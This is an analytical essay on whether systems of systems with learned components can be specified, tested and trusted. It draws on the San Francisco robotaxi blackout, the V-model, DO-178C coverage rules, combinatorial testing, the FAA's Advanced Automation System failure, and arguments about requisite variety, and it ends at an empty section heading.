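# Engineering Systems of Systems That Learn: Whether Emergent Behaviour Can Be Specified, Tested and Trusted

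## What systems of systems, emergence and learned behaviour are

A system of systems is a set of systems, each useful and managed on its own, that together do something none of them does alone. The internet and the worldwide network of cash machines are examples. Engineers have treated systems of systems as a distinct class since at least the 1990s. More and more now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

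A driverless taxi ride in San Francisco, for example, depends on the cars, on remote staff who answer queries from the cars, on traffic signals, on the power grid that feeds the signals, and on police and fire crews who need the same streets. Most of the city's driverless taxis belong to Waymo. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, as Fortune (2025) reported, and signals went dark on many streets. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and occasionally to ask the remote staff for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo halted the service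 and resumed it a day later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

The disruption extended well beyond Waymo's passengers. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times. One wait on hold lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a filing with the state regulator, San Francisco listed three reports of driverless cars directly affecting the fire department's response.

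### Five characteristics, two of which define the class

Mark Maier, an engineer at The Aerospace Corporation, listed the five characteristics that the field still uses. Sage and Cuppan (2001) explain them in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*. San Francisco has an example of each.

| Characteristic | Meaning | In San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Each system does useful work even when separated from the rest | The signals direct human drivers whether or not any robotaxi is running |
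| Managerial independence | Separate owners acquire the systems and run them for their own purposes | Waymo, the power utility and the fire department answer to different people |
| Geographic distribution | The systems often lie far apart and exchange little except information | A loose fit: the grid supplies the signals with energy |
| Evolutionary development | The whole is never complete, and its functions change with experience | Waymo updates its software and the city alters its signals, each on its own schedule |
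| Emergent behaviour | The whole does things that no component does | Traffic flows, or jams |

Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, defines a system of systems by the two kinds of independence alone. He argues that a class of systems deserves its own name only if its members need a different kind of engineering. Geographic distance does not meet this test, because an air-defence network under a single strong command poses much the same design problem on one warship as across hundreds of square miles. Having systems as components does not distinguish the class either, since a personal computer's disk drive and monitor are themselves systems. Emergence also fails to distinguish it, because on the usual definition every system does something that its components do not.

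Because the parts are independent, the designer of the whole cannot order their owners to do anything, and an owner who sees no benefit may leave. The designer therefore works mostly on the interfaces, meaning the standards by which the parts communicate, and on giving the owners a reason to keep cooperating. Maier adds that systems that meet only one of the two criteria typically have problems.

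Sage and Cuppan count a system as a system of systems if it has a majority of the five characteristics. That seems too loose. A single company's network could have three of the five by being widely spread, always changing and full of emergent behaviour, even though its owner could order any part of it redesigned. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, a page in the systems engineers' online reference work, follows Maier's stricter rule.

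Under the stricter rule, Waymo's fleet alone is probably not a system of systems, because one company runs both the cars and the remote assistance. The fleet is a constituent system, one of the independently run systems that make up a larger system of systems, along with the traffic signals, the grid and the emergency services. Engineers also classify systems of systems by how much central authority they have, and the larger one here has very little. Each operator could repair only its own part. Waymo could update its whole fleet with information about regional outages, and began to do so within days, but it could not keep the signals lit, and the dispatchers could do nothing about Waymo's hotline.

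### Emergence, wanted and unwanted

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that belongs to no single part and arises from how the parts interact. A traffic jam is emergent, but a car's weight is not, because it is the sum of the weights of its parts however they are arranged. *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence* (Axelsson, 2022) sorts emergent phenomena by how hard they are to deduce from the parts. *Weak* emergence, a notion Axelsson takes from the philosopher Mark Bedau, covers whatever follows from the parts and their arrangement but takes at least a simulation to discover. *Strong* emergence would be impossible to deduce even in principle, and philosophers disagree about whether it exists in nature. Engineers can mostly ignore that dispute, because the weak sense is the one that matters for a fleet or a power grid, where in practice somebody has to run the whole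 system, or a simulation of it, to see what it does.

Axelsson prefers to think of a scale from easy to hard, and the San Francisco backlog shows why. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 remote staff each clear one request a minute. While the cars send 15 requests a minute, waits stay short. If the rate rises to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach anyone. Someone could have predicted this much by hand.

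A hand calculation does not show where the waiting cars will be. A car that stops in an intersection holds up the cars behind it, and some of those may then need help too, so the queue can keep growing. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, and he suspects that this is difficult for an operator whose methods treat each car as independent. Somebody would have had to simulate the fleet in a city without power, or wait for a blackout, to learn which streets would jam and when.

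Scale also mattered. Waymo's confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and, according to the company, had worked in smaller outages. The cars coped at first on 20 December too, but Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that the difficulty came as the outage continued into the evening and more cars sent requests, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The company would have learned little about that evening from a successful trial with a small fleet or a short outage.

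Emergence can be desirable. *Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems* (Bondavalli, Bouchenak and Kopetz, 2016) treats emergent services as the whole purpose of connecting independent systems. Its example is a tourist abroad who withdraws local currency from an account at home, a service that neither the foreign cash machine nor the home bank could provide alone. Unwanted emergence also arises through interaction, sometimes from the same rule that produces a wanted effect. The confirmation check that makes a doubtful crossing safer on an ordinary day also helped to block the street during the blackout. Whether an effect is wanted also depends on who is affected. A passenger may not mind sitting in a cautiously parked taxi, but the fire crew stuck behind it will.

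### Behaviour that comes from training

Writers on machine learning also speak of emergent behaviour, but they usually mean behaviour that arises inside a single component through training.

The usual learned component is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Suppose engineers want a network that predicts where a cyclist will be three seconds from now. They collect recordings of real streets, in which the right answer is available because the recording runs on. Next they choose an objective, a formula that scores how wrong the network is. A simple one is the average squared distance between the predicted and the actual position:

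L(w) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is what the sensors recorded in example i, yᵢ is where the cyclist then went, f is the network, w stands for all its weights and n is the number of examples. An algorithm calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

∇L(w) stands for those calculations for all the weights, and η is the step size. The algorithm repeats this step many times, in practice on small batches of examples, until the errors stop shrinking. When there is no right answer to copy, engineers can use a reward instead. For example, the network controls a simulated car, and the algorithm makes the actions that earned reward more likely.

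The engineers choose the data, the objective and the layout of the network, and the weights follow from those choices. The network may well learn to predict a turn when a cyclist glances over one shoulder, but nobody wrote that rule into the code, and the engineers may never find out that the network relies on it. Where there is little data, the objective barely constrains the network's behaviour. Two networks can score equally well on recordings made at working traffic signals and behave quite differently at one that is unlit.

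A neural network's behaviour also arises from interaction, among its weights, and in that sense is emergent too. But weights have no separate owners or purposes, and one team can change all of them at once. The distinction affects where engineers should look for the cause of a surprise. Interacting systems can produce a surprise in combination even when each behaves exactly as its maker expects. A surprise from training is already present in one component and would show up if that component ran alone.

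The blackout is mainly evidence about interaction. Waymo describes the four-way stop as a matter of design and the confirmation check as a protocol it set. It does not say what part trained networks play in deciding when a car requests confirmation, so citing the episode as a failure of machine learning goes beyond what the company has disclosed.

The two sources combine once learned components share an environment. A network trained on recordings of human traffic is suited to streets full of human drivers. When several hundred driverless cars operate in one district, each becomes part of the others' surroundings, which the recordings no longer describe. Identical software makes this worse because the cars tend to respond alike to similar conditions. Human drivers hesitate at an unlit traffic signal in different ways, but a whole fleet can do the same awkward thing within the same few minutes.

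Retraining adds a slower feedback loop. Axelsson discusses services that gather information about traffic jams and guide drivers around them, so that the state of the whole system affects what its elements do. Suppose such a service used a network trained to forecast traffic. Drivers would follow its advice, traffic would shift, and the next round of training data would reflect the previous forecasts. Testing the network on old recordings would miss this effect, because the recorded traffic never responded to its forecasts.

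### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check the system's behaviour against. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users need, which may differ from what is specified. Testing verifies only the cases that somebody tries. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof about a model of the system to cover every case in the model, but only those cases.

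A system can pass verification and fail validation, and something close to that seems to have happened in San Francisco. A car that stopped at a dark signal, sent its request and waited was apparently doing what Waymo had designed it to do. The figure of 7,000 crossings also suggests this, although it is the company's own count and gives no success rate without the number of attempts. That number can't be inferred from the stops of two minutes or longer, since a car may stop for other reasons. But the city needed streets that a fire engine could get through. That is a requirement on the whole system of systems, and it is not obvious who had the authority to write it, let alone test for it. According to SEBoK, this is common, and often the only good measure of how a system of systems performs comes from actual operation, or from estimates based on models and simulation.

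Learned components make the specification harder to write. No one has defined a pedestrian in terms of a camera's pixel values, and if someone could, there would be less reason to train a network to recognise one. In practice, the training examples and objective stand in for a specification, but they do not specify what to do in cases the examples omit. The list of situations to cover also never seems complete. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities that keep meeting situations for which they have "no script". *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again that day, this time because they had run out of charge.

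### The question in three parts

The questions about a system of systems with learned components, then, are whether anyone can specify what the whole should do, whether tests can show how it will behave in untested conditions, and what would justify trusting it when nobody fully understands it.

Engineers and researchers have given five broad answers. The conventional view is that engineers should divide the system into parts, specify each part and its interfaces, and integrate them under control. Advocates of growing and learning reply that some systems are too large and changeable for this, so much of the wanted behaviour has to come from training or interaction. Their critics hold that nobody can verify behaviour that nobody specified, so it does not deserve trust where lives depend on it. Some engineers would keep the learned part but use a simpler, verified mechanism to hold it within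 specified limits. Others would base trust on performance in tests and in operation.

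## The conventional view: divide, specify and integrate

Airliners and spacecraft work reliably although no single engineer understands a whole one. Systems engineers attribute this to their method. They write down what the whole system must do, divide it into parts, specify each part closely enough for a separate team to build it, and then join the parts in stages, testing at every stage. When a large project goes wrong, they tend to look first for a skipped step.

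### The V-model

Engineers usually draw the method as a V. The left arm runs down from the users' needs, through requirements and architecture, to the detailed design of components. The right arm runs back up through levels of testing, each matched to a level on the left. In the National Academies' *Summary of Workshop Discussions*, which records talks among aerospace and defence software managers, operational tests correspond to the requirements and unit tests to the detailed design.

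Suppose engineers are building a landing-gear warning for an airliner (the example is invented and much simplified). Crews should not land with the wheels up, and from this need the engineers derive a testable requirement: the warning shall sound within one second whenever the wheels are not locked down and the aircraft either is below 800 feet or has its flaps set for landing. In the architecture, they divide both the work and the one-second limit among an altimeter, switches on the wheels and flaps, a computer, a loudspeaker and the data network that connects them. The sensors might get 0.2 seconds, the network 0.1, the computer 0.3 and the loudspeaker 0.2, which leaves 0.2 in reserve. Each figure goes into a component specification, along with the format of every message, so that separate teams can build the parts independently.

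On the way up, programmers test the decision routine alone against its detailed design. Integrators connect the computer to a real altimeter and check messages and timing against the architecture. To verify the complete system, testers check that the warning sounds within a second in the cases the requirement covers. Suppose the system passes, but when pilots try it in a simulator as part of validation, the alarm goes off on the first take-off as they raise the wheels at 200 feet. The system meets its specification, which is wrong, so the engineers have to amend the requirement, perhaps so that the warning sounds only when the engines are throttled back, and work through the V again.

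Traceability keeps such a change manageable. It is a record that links every requirement, in both directions, to the design and code that implement it and the tests that check it. Engineers can use it to look up what depends on the height condition before they alter it. They can also find requirements that are unverified because they have no test, and code that has no requirement, either because nobody asked for the function or because a requirement is missing.

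### Why division works

Herbert Simon gave the classic explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside each part are much stronger than those between parts. One of his examples is a building in which well-insulated walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly between the cubicles of one room and slowly between rooms. An engineer predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes can therefore ignore the other rooms. To predict it over a day, the engineer needs only the other rooms' average temperatures.

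Simon also explained the advantage of assembling things in stages. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each, and whose unfinished work falls apart whenever they put it down to answer the telephone. If the chance of an interruption at each part is one in a hundred, a watchmaker who adds all the parts in one run finishes about 43 times in a million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). One who builds stable units of ten parts finishes each unit about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and loses at most a few minutes' work to an interruption. Staged integration limits the damage from a mistake in much the same way.

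Software has no internal boundaries unless its designers create them. David Parnas, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. In the first, each processing step had its own module. In the second, each module hid a design decision that was likely to change, such as how the program stored its text. A change to the storage format would have affected every module in the first version but only one in the second, because the other modules got each character or line by calling the storage module and did not depend on how it was stored.

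A set of n systems has n(n − 1)/2 possible interfaces between pairs. That is 45 for 10 systems and 1,225 for 50, so five times as many systems have about 27 times as many possible interfaces. If the architect sorts the 50 systems into five groups of ten and allows only one controlled interface between any two groups, there are 45 possible interfaces inside each group and 10 between groups, for a total of 235. If all 50 systems connect to one common standard instead, there are 50 connections to check. The number of interfaces matters in practice because, according to speakers at the National Academies workshop, components that interact more tend to have more faults, and the faults take more effort to correct.

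However, the count includes only the interfaces that someone has recognised. In San Francisco, robotaxis and fire engines could affect one another without a data link because they shared the road. The strength of an interaction can also change. A waiting robotaxi normally has little effect on the fire department, but during the blackout the effect was strong enough for the city to report it to the state regulator. A division that suits normal operation may therefore work badly in an emergency.

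### How many conditions must coincide

Even a well-divided system has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. This gives 10²⁰ possible combinations, and most budgets cover a few hundred tests. They argue that testers may not need most of the combinations, because real failures seem to depend on only a few conditions at once. For example, if a microwave oven fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, any set of tests that includes every pair of settings will expose the fault.

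Kuhn and his colleagues, who worked at the standards institute NIST and at NASA, drew on failure reports from several kinds of software. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. For an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. The researchers added 329 error reports from a large distributed NASA system still in development. Across all the software they reviewed, at most four to six conditions had to coincide to cause a failure.

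This greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. There are 4,845 ways to pick four of the 20 inputs, and each choice has 10⁴ combinations of values, which gives 48,450,000 four-way combinations. But each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these at once. If no combination were repeated, 10,000 tests would be enough. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 are needed in practice, which a computer can generate and run. One tool covered all the pairs with 180 tests.

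The finding has held up well as an observation. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that thousands of failure reports have still shown no more than six interacting variables. But *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, also from NIST, acknowledges that such tests cannot guarantee to find every defect. Failure reports cover only the failures that people noticed and could explain, so a fault that needs ten rare conditions could stay hidden for decades. Of 342 medical recalls, 233 gave too little information for the researchers to count the conditions. When inputs vary continuously, testers must also group the values and assume that one value represents its whole group. The method may also suit software poorly when failures depend on the order of events, a serious limitation for systems of systems. The backlog at Waymo grew out of the timing and number of requests over an evening,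 which no table of settings would have included.

### Airborne software

DO-178C is probably the best example of the conventional method. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the standard in 2011, and aviation authorities accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). Level A software must satisfy 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D.

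Developers start from the requirements that the aircraft's designers have assigned to the software. They refine these into high-level requirements, and then into low-level ones so detailed that a programmer can write the code without further information. Testers write tests from the requirements rather than from the code. They then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there, so measuring coverage is partly a way to find behaviour that nobody specified. The developers have to resolve each case.

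At Level C the tests must execute every statement, and at Level B they must also take every decision both ways. Level A adds a stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The original decision in the landing-gear warning has three conditions, and four tests are enough for it:

| Wheels not locked | Below 800 feet | Flaps set for landing | Warning |
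|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| No | Yes | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

The first two rows differ only in the wheels, the first and third only in the height, and the last two only in the flaps. Testing every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions, the rule may require as few as 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

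Investigators have rarely traced an airliner crash to code that departed from its requirements. That is an impressive record for such widely used software, although DO-178C is not the only reason for it. Airliners also carry duplicate equipment and trained pilots, and airlines report and study their incidents. The record would also look worse if it included crashes caused by flawed requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The code appears to have met its requirements. The mistake was to give the function so much control based on one sensor, and even complete structural coverage would not have revealed it.

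### Where a neural network breaks the method

Suppose the same airliner gets a camera and a neural network that finds the runway in the picture. Engineers can still specify the network's interface, its time limit and a high-level requirement, for example that it must place the runway's edges within a stated error on a stated share of approaches. But between the component's specification and its detailed design, there should be low-level requirements from which somebody could write the network's behaviour directly, and there are none. The training algorithm set the weights by reducing an average error over many pictures, so nobody can trace the value of a particular weight to a requirement the way an engineer can trace the number 800 in the landing-gear warning.

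Coverage then loses most of its meaning. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a handful of pictures may execute every statement, including the ones that lead to a wrong answer in fog. Testers will have shown that the program does its arithmetic correctly, but nearly everything that matters about its behaviour lies in the weights. There is also little reason to expect that six pixels would be enough to trigger a failure, as six settings were in the programs that Kuhn and colleagues studied. Retraining can alter every weight at once, and then no trace can show which tests the team may safely skip.

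A team can still use the rest of the V by treating the network as a sealed component and keeping requirements, interfaces and integration tests around it. According to *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026), industry still does roughly this, but developers add the assurance arguments afterwards, which leads to brittle systems and weak cases for certification. *IDDMBSE* instead proposes using data at every step of the V. Engineers use calculation to rule out poor designs, and reserve scarce simulations and field trials for cases where calculation cannot settle whether the design meets a requirement. For behaviour that they cannot model formally, they estimate failure rates statistically and monitor the system in use. This restores the link between the requirement and the evidence, but it does not explain the individual weights, so aviation regulators have begun to prepare separate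 rules for learned components.

### When nobody commands the whole

The V-model also assumes that someone has the authority to divide the system. Norman and Kuras, two engineers at the MITRE Corporation, write in *Engineering Complex Systems* that the traditional method needs a clear outcome known in advance, a single manager, central control of change, and money and people that the manager can move to where they are needed. They argue that the risk rises dramatically if any one of these is missing.

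Practitioners sort systems of systems by how much of that authority exists. Maier described three types in 1998, and Judith Dahmann and Kristen Baldwin added the acknowledged type in 2008, after studying American defence programmes.

| Type | Authority over the whole | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs it for a set purpose, and the parts normally obey | An air-defence network under one command |
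| Acknowledged | It has a manager and goals, but the parts keep their own owners and budgets | A military air operations centre |
| Collaborative | Owners cooperate by choice, and a central body can propose standards but hardly enforce them | The internet |
| Virtual | It has no central manager and no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web |

In a directed system, engineers can apply the V-model with few changes. The manager of an acknowledged system has to negotiate, typically by agreeing on interfaces with each owner and fitting joint tests around the owners' release dates. In a collaborative system, the specification covers only the shared standards, and each owner uses the V-model internally. Nobody can specify a virtual system as a whole. An operator can only watch how the other systems behave and design its own system to cope with them. San Francisco's streets on the night of the blackout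 were closest to a virtual system, even though regulators had some power over several of the operators.

The US Air Force's air operations centre shows how hard even an acknowledged system can be to engineer. Norman and Kuras describe it as an assembly of more than 80 elements, enough for 3,160 possible pairs. One office was responsible for the centre, but many of the elements were paid for by other offices with other customers to satisfy. Those offices had little reason to follow the centre's design, and the responsible office could not make them. Integration began only after the elements had reached their main customers, so the working centre always lagged behind its elements. Norman and Kuras offer their methods for such cases as an addition to traditional systems engineering, which they still recommend for the elements.

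### The Advanced Automation System

Researchers dispute the software failure rates that critics of conventional engineering often quote from the Standish Group, a consultancy whose 1994 CHAOS report classed only 16% of projects as successes. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold found in 2006 that the report's average cost overrun of 189% was far above what other surveys had found, and that Standish had not properly explained how it chose its projects. J. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef objected in 2010 that Standish defined success by whether a project met its original estimates. An organisation that pads its estimates will therefore look competent. An audited account of a single large failure, such as one at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is better evidence.

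The FAA conceived the Advanced Automation System in the early 1980s to replace the computers, software and controllers' workstations in American air traffic control. The agency also planned to merge more than 200 facilities into 23 and add automation that would let airlines fly more fuel-efficient routes. Dillingham (1998) traces the estimates in *Air Traffic Control*, testimony to Congress from its audit office, the GAO. In 1983 the FAA expected to spend $2.5 billion and finish in 1996. When IBM won the development contract in 1988, the estimate was $4.8 billion. By 1994 it had risen to as much as $7.6 billion, with completion possibly as late as 2003.

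*Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that the FAA never terminated the whole contract, although people usually say that it cancelled the system in 1994. One of the five segments, which linked the centres' computers to radars and other outside systems, was complete and in use. The FAA scaled back the new workstations for high-altitude control and kept them under another name. It dropped two segments in 1994 and the one for airport towers in 1997. It had spent about $2.6 billion, of which the auditors counted some $1.5 billion as lost. A participant quoted by Baseline, a trade magazine, thought the project might be "the greatest failure in the history of organized work".

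Most official reviewers blamed management. Li (1994), also testifying for GAO in *Advanced Automation System*, blamed an overambitious plan, weak supervision of IBM and indecision about requirements, and rejected the argument that low funding or procurement rules were responsible. The DOT Office of Inspector General added that the FAA had tried to do research, development and production at the same time. GAO's *Air Traffic Control*, a later review of the whole modernisation programme, says that the agency, hoping to go faster, had combined phases that federal guidance kept separate. On this account, the FAA did not follow the conventional method, so its failure is not evidence against the method.

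Hilburn, Squires and colleagues take this view furthest in *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*. They wrote up the case for the systems engineers' reference work as an example of what can happen without systems engineering, and they list skipped test milestones and more than 500 requirements changes to one segment in 1990. Some of their detail needs caution. They say those changes forced programmers to rewrite 150,000 lines of code for $242 million, or about $1,600 a line, but they put the FAA's actual cost at $700 to $900 a line. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1991), which attributes an increase of about the same sum to 63 contract modifications, is probably the safer source. The view also has a logical problem, because no project could count against the method if every success is taken to show that it works and every failure that somebody misapplied it.

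The other explanation is that the system was too complex for anyone to specify in advance. Li ranked its software among the most complex in the world. It had to carry out hundreds of functions within seconds and recover from its own failures without losing data. The FAA required key parts to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. IBM's design for meeting this requirement was so complicated that by 1994 IBM had added, changed or deleted about as much code in the main segment as the segment contained. Interim tests made the software look better than it was. IBM ran it for 49 hours on 62 consoles, nearly twice as long as the test demanded, but the contract called for 210 consoles running continuously. Almost 2,100 trouble reports were also still open. Cases like this persuade some theorists to reserve the conventional process for projects that are not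 too complex, as Bar-Yam (2003) does in *When systems engineering fails*.

In *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, a memoir of his work on the programme as an analyst at MITRE, Nelson (2024) finds no clear consensus among participants on what went wrong. Many of his colleagues called the programme a "big bang" that should have been a gradual evolution. Nelson objects that engineers develop parts, and that nobody can "evolve" a whole system on purpose. He also thinks that breaking up the programme had a drawback, since the FAA was still renewing the separate pieces nearly two decades after the original schedule.

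The two explanations overlap more than their advocates admit, because much of the complexity came from decisions that managers could have made differently. The clearest case is the limit of three seconds a year, which the FAA relaxed to five minutes in 1994. That was still much stricter than the existing requirement, which allowed two hours. The FAA also gave up electronic flight strips and the merger into 23 sites. Dillingham told Congress that the reduced workstation project was within budget and on schedule in March 1998. The FAA also always had more authority than the air operations centre's office, since it owned the facilities, controlled the contract and received most of the money it asked for. It mainly lacked one of the four conditions that Norman and Kuras list, a stable idea of what it wanted.

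Some smaller projects also went badly. The replacement system for air traffic control near airports fell behind schedule while its contractor wrote 130 lines of code per person per month instead of the planned 240. Controllers who reviewed it raised 98 concerns, including a menu that covered aircraft positions. A later $2.1 billion system for high-altitude control was at least $330 million over budget by 2011, and testing at the initial sites revealed significant software problems, according to AIN's *Eram Development Reminiscent of Failed AAS Program* (2013).

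The FAA is now attempting another broad overhaul, for which Congress appropriated $12.5 billion in 2025. This time it has hired an outside firm, Peraton, as integrator for $1.5 billion, CNA's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul management contract worth $1.5 billion* reports. AVweb's *GAO: Major Cost, Schedule Gaps in ATC Overhaul* reports that in September 2026 GAO's auditors found the agency running the first phase from 11,389 separate project schedules, with no integrated master schedule and no reliable estimate of the lifetime cost. With separate schedules, several crews can be sent to one facility without anyone coordinating their effect on air traffic. The auditors recommended that the FAA produce both the master schedule and the cost estimate, and the transportation department partially agreed.

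## The case for growing and learning what cannot be specified

GAO's auditors want the FAA to bring its thousands of schedules under one master plan. Advocates of growing and learning believe that some systems are beyond any such plan, however good the planners are. They reached this view from cybernetics, software engineering and machine learning. No single author makes the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

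1. A controller can keep a system on course only if it has enough different responses for the situations that arise.
2. A person, or a hierarchy that passes its decisions through one person, can handle only a limited number of possibilities in a given time.
3. Some systems need more coordinated behaviour than that.
4. The users of such systems want conflicting things, and discover some of what they want only through use.
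5. So nobody can write a complete specification for these systems in advance.
6. Variation and selection can produce behaviour that nobody specified, as they have in living things and in markets.
7. So engineers should create the conditions in which such systems grow or learn, and stop trying to design them as wholes.

Planning could have all these limits and evolution might still do no better, so step 6 needs evidence of its own.

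### How much a planner can direct

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). By variety he meant the number of states that an observer can tell apart. Suppose a controller faces 12 kinds of disturbance, and each needs a different response to bring about the wanted outcome. With 12 responses, the controller can always succeed. With three, it can succeed against only three of the disturbances, and the outcomes will take at least 12/3 = 4 different values. With variety measured in logarithms, the law is:

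V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each disturbance needs its own response. If one response suits many disturbances, as braking does on the road, a controller can manage with far fewer responses than there are disturbances.

Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist who heads the New England Complex Systems Institute, extended the law to tasks that need several parts to act together. *About engineering complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2005) calls the result multiscale analysis. For example, a city might have 12 fire crews and eight districts. Each crew can go to any district, so it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of variety. The city can send the crews out separately, in groups or all together.

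| How the crews operate | Possible deployments | Variety, D(k) | Crews per group, k | k × D(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 8¹², about 69 billion | 36 bits | 1 | 36 |
| In three groups of four | 8³ = 512 | 9 bits | 4 | 36 |
| All together | 8 | 3 bits | 12 | 36 |

The last column never changes because, in Bar-Yam's model, N parts with v bits each always satisfy Nv = Σ k D(k). The city can therefore have larger teams only by giving up some choice about where to send them.

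A chief who has time to choose one of eight orders also has 3 bits, which is enough to direct all 12 crews as a single body. Directing three independent groups takes 9 bits, so the city needs either three chiefs or crews that coordinate among themselves. In general, C managers who can each handle v bits can coordinate at most Cv bits of group behaviour. Bar-Yam concludes that dividing a project into parts stops working when the parts interact so much that the person at the top cannot coordinate them.

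The step from fire chiefs to designers has a gap, because a chief has minutes, whereas a design team has years and can write things down. A short rule can also produce a huge variety of behaviour. "Send the four nearest free crews" covers every fire in the city without anyone having to picture each one. Bar-Yam's proof counts possible actions, but how hard they are to specify depends on how briefly someone can describe them.

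In *Making Things Work*, Bar-Yam (2004) uses a theorem to argue that nobody can adequately test a complex system, because there are too many combinations of conditions to try. The theorem has the same weakness, since testers may not need to try every combination if only a few conditions ever matter together, as Kuhn and colleagues found in ordinary software.

Air traffic control is Bar-Yam's main example. He argues that the Apollo programme had to take one piece of equipment to a particular place and usually bring it back, whereas controllers have to keep every pair of aircraft apart every day, in all conditions. With 5,000 aircraft aloft, there are about 12.5 million pairs. However, controllers already divide the sky into sectors. A sector with 15 aircraft has 105 pairs, so 333 such sectors have about 35,000 in total, plus some pairs across the boundaries. As Simon would have expected, the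 complexity of the job depends partly on how well people have divided it.

Multiscale analysis therefore shows that there is a limit to the complexity a hierarchy can handle, but not that any given project exceeds it. For evidence that projects do, Bar-Yam relies on experience. He lists nine abandoned projects, including a London ambulance dispatch system that may have caused 20 deaths in 48 hours, and cites a survey with failure rates like those of the disputed Standish report. A list of failures cannot show how often equally complex projects succeed. He also writes that the Advanced Automation System brought no improvement at all, although auditors found one of its segments in use.

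### Cities and buildings

Step 4 of the argument doesn't depend on a limit to how much planners can keep in mind. In the mid-2000s the US Army asked the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University how anyone could build systems with billions of lines of code. Feiler, Gabriel and colleagues (2006) replied in *Ultra-Large-Scale Systems* that size was only part of the difficulty. They compared the large systems of the time to buildings and future ones to cities. An architect can specify a building, but a city takes shape as many people build and alter parts of it for their own purposes. Zoning laws, building codes and shared services such as roads hold it together.

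Some requirements for such a system cannot be known in advance, because each attempted solution changes what people think the problem is. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked" in 1973. Other requirements conflict. One group of users may accept more errors to get quick answers, while another would rather wait for accurate ones. Engineers usually expect someone to resolve such a conflict once, for everybody. Feiler and colleagues expected that in a very large system people would have to settle many conflicts locally, and sometimes settle the same conflict differently in different places.

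They also expected the system to change while in use, with several groups altering it at once, because it would be too big to replace and too important to switch off. They expected failures every day. A file transfer that fails once in a million uses will fail once a day on average if people use it a million times a day. A city has enough fires to justify a fire brigade, though no single building does. Likewise, engineers should provide permanent services that contain failures, since they cannot remove every defect.

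This is a good description of San Francisco's streets, where the robotaxi company, its passengers and the fire department want different things from the same road. It is less complete as guidance for engineers. Feiler and colleagues offer the Web as the closest existing example, but they acknowledge that most of its elements can fail without much effect on many users, and that its original designers paid little attention to security. A military network would be more tightly connected and under attack. Cities also contain a lot of conventional engineering, since somebody specified each bridge and water main. Feiler and colleagues accept this and say their vision is "not unbridled anarchy".

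### Incentives and automated search

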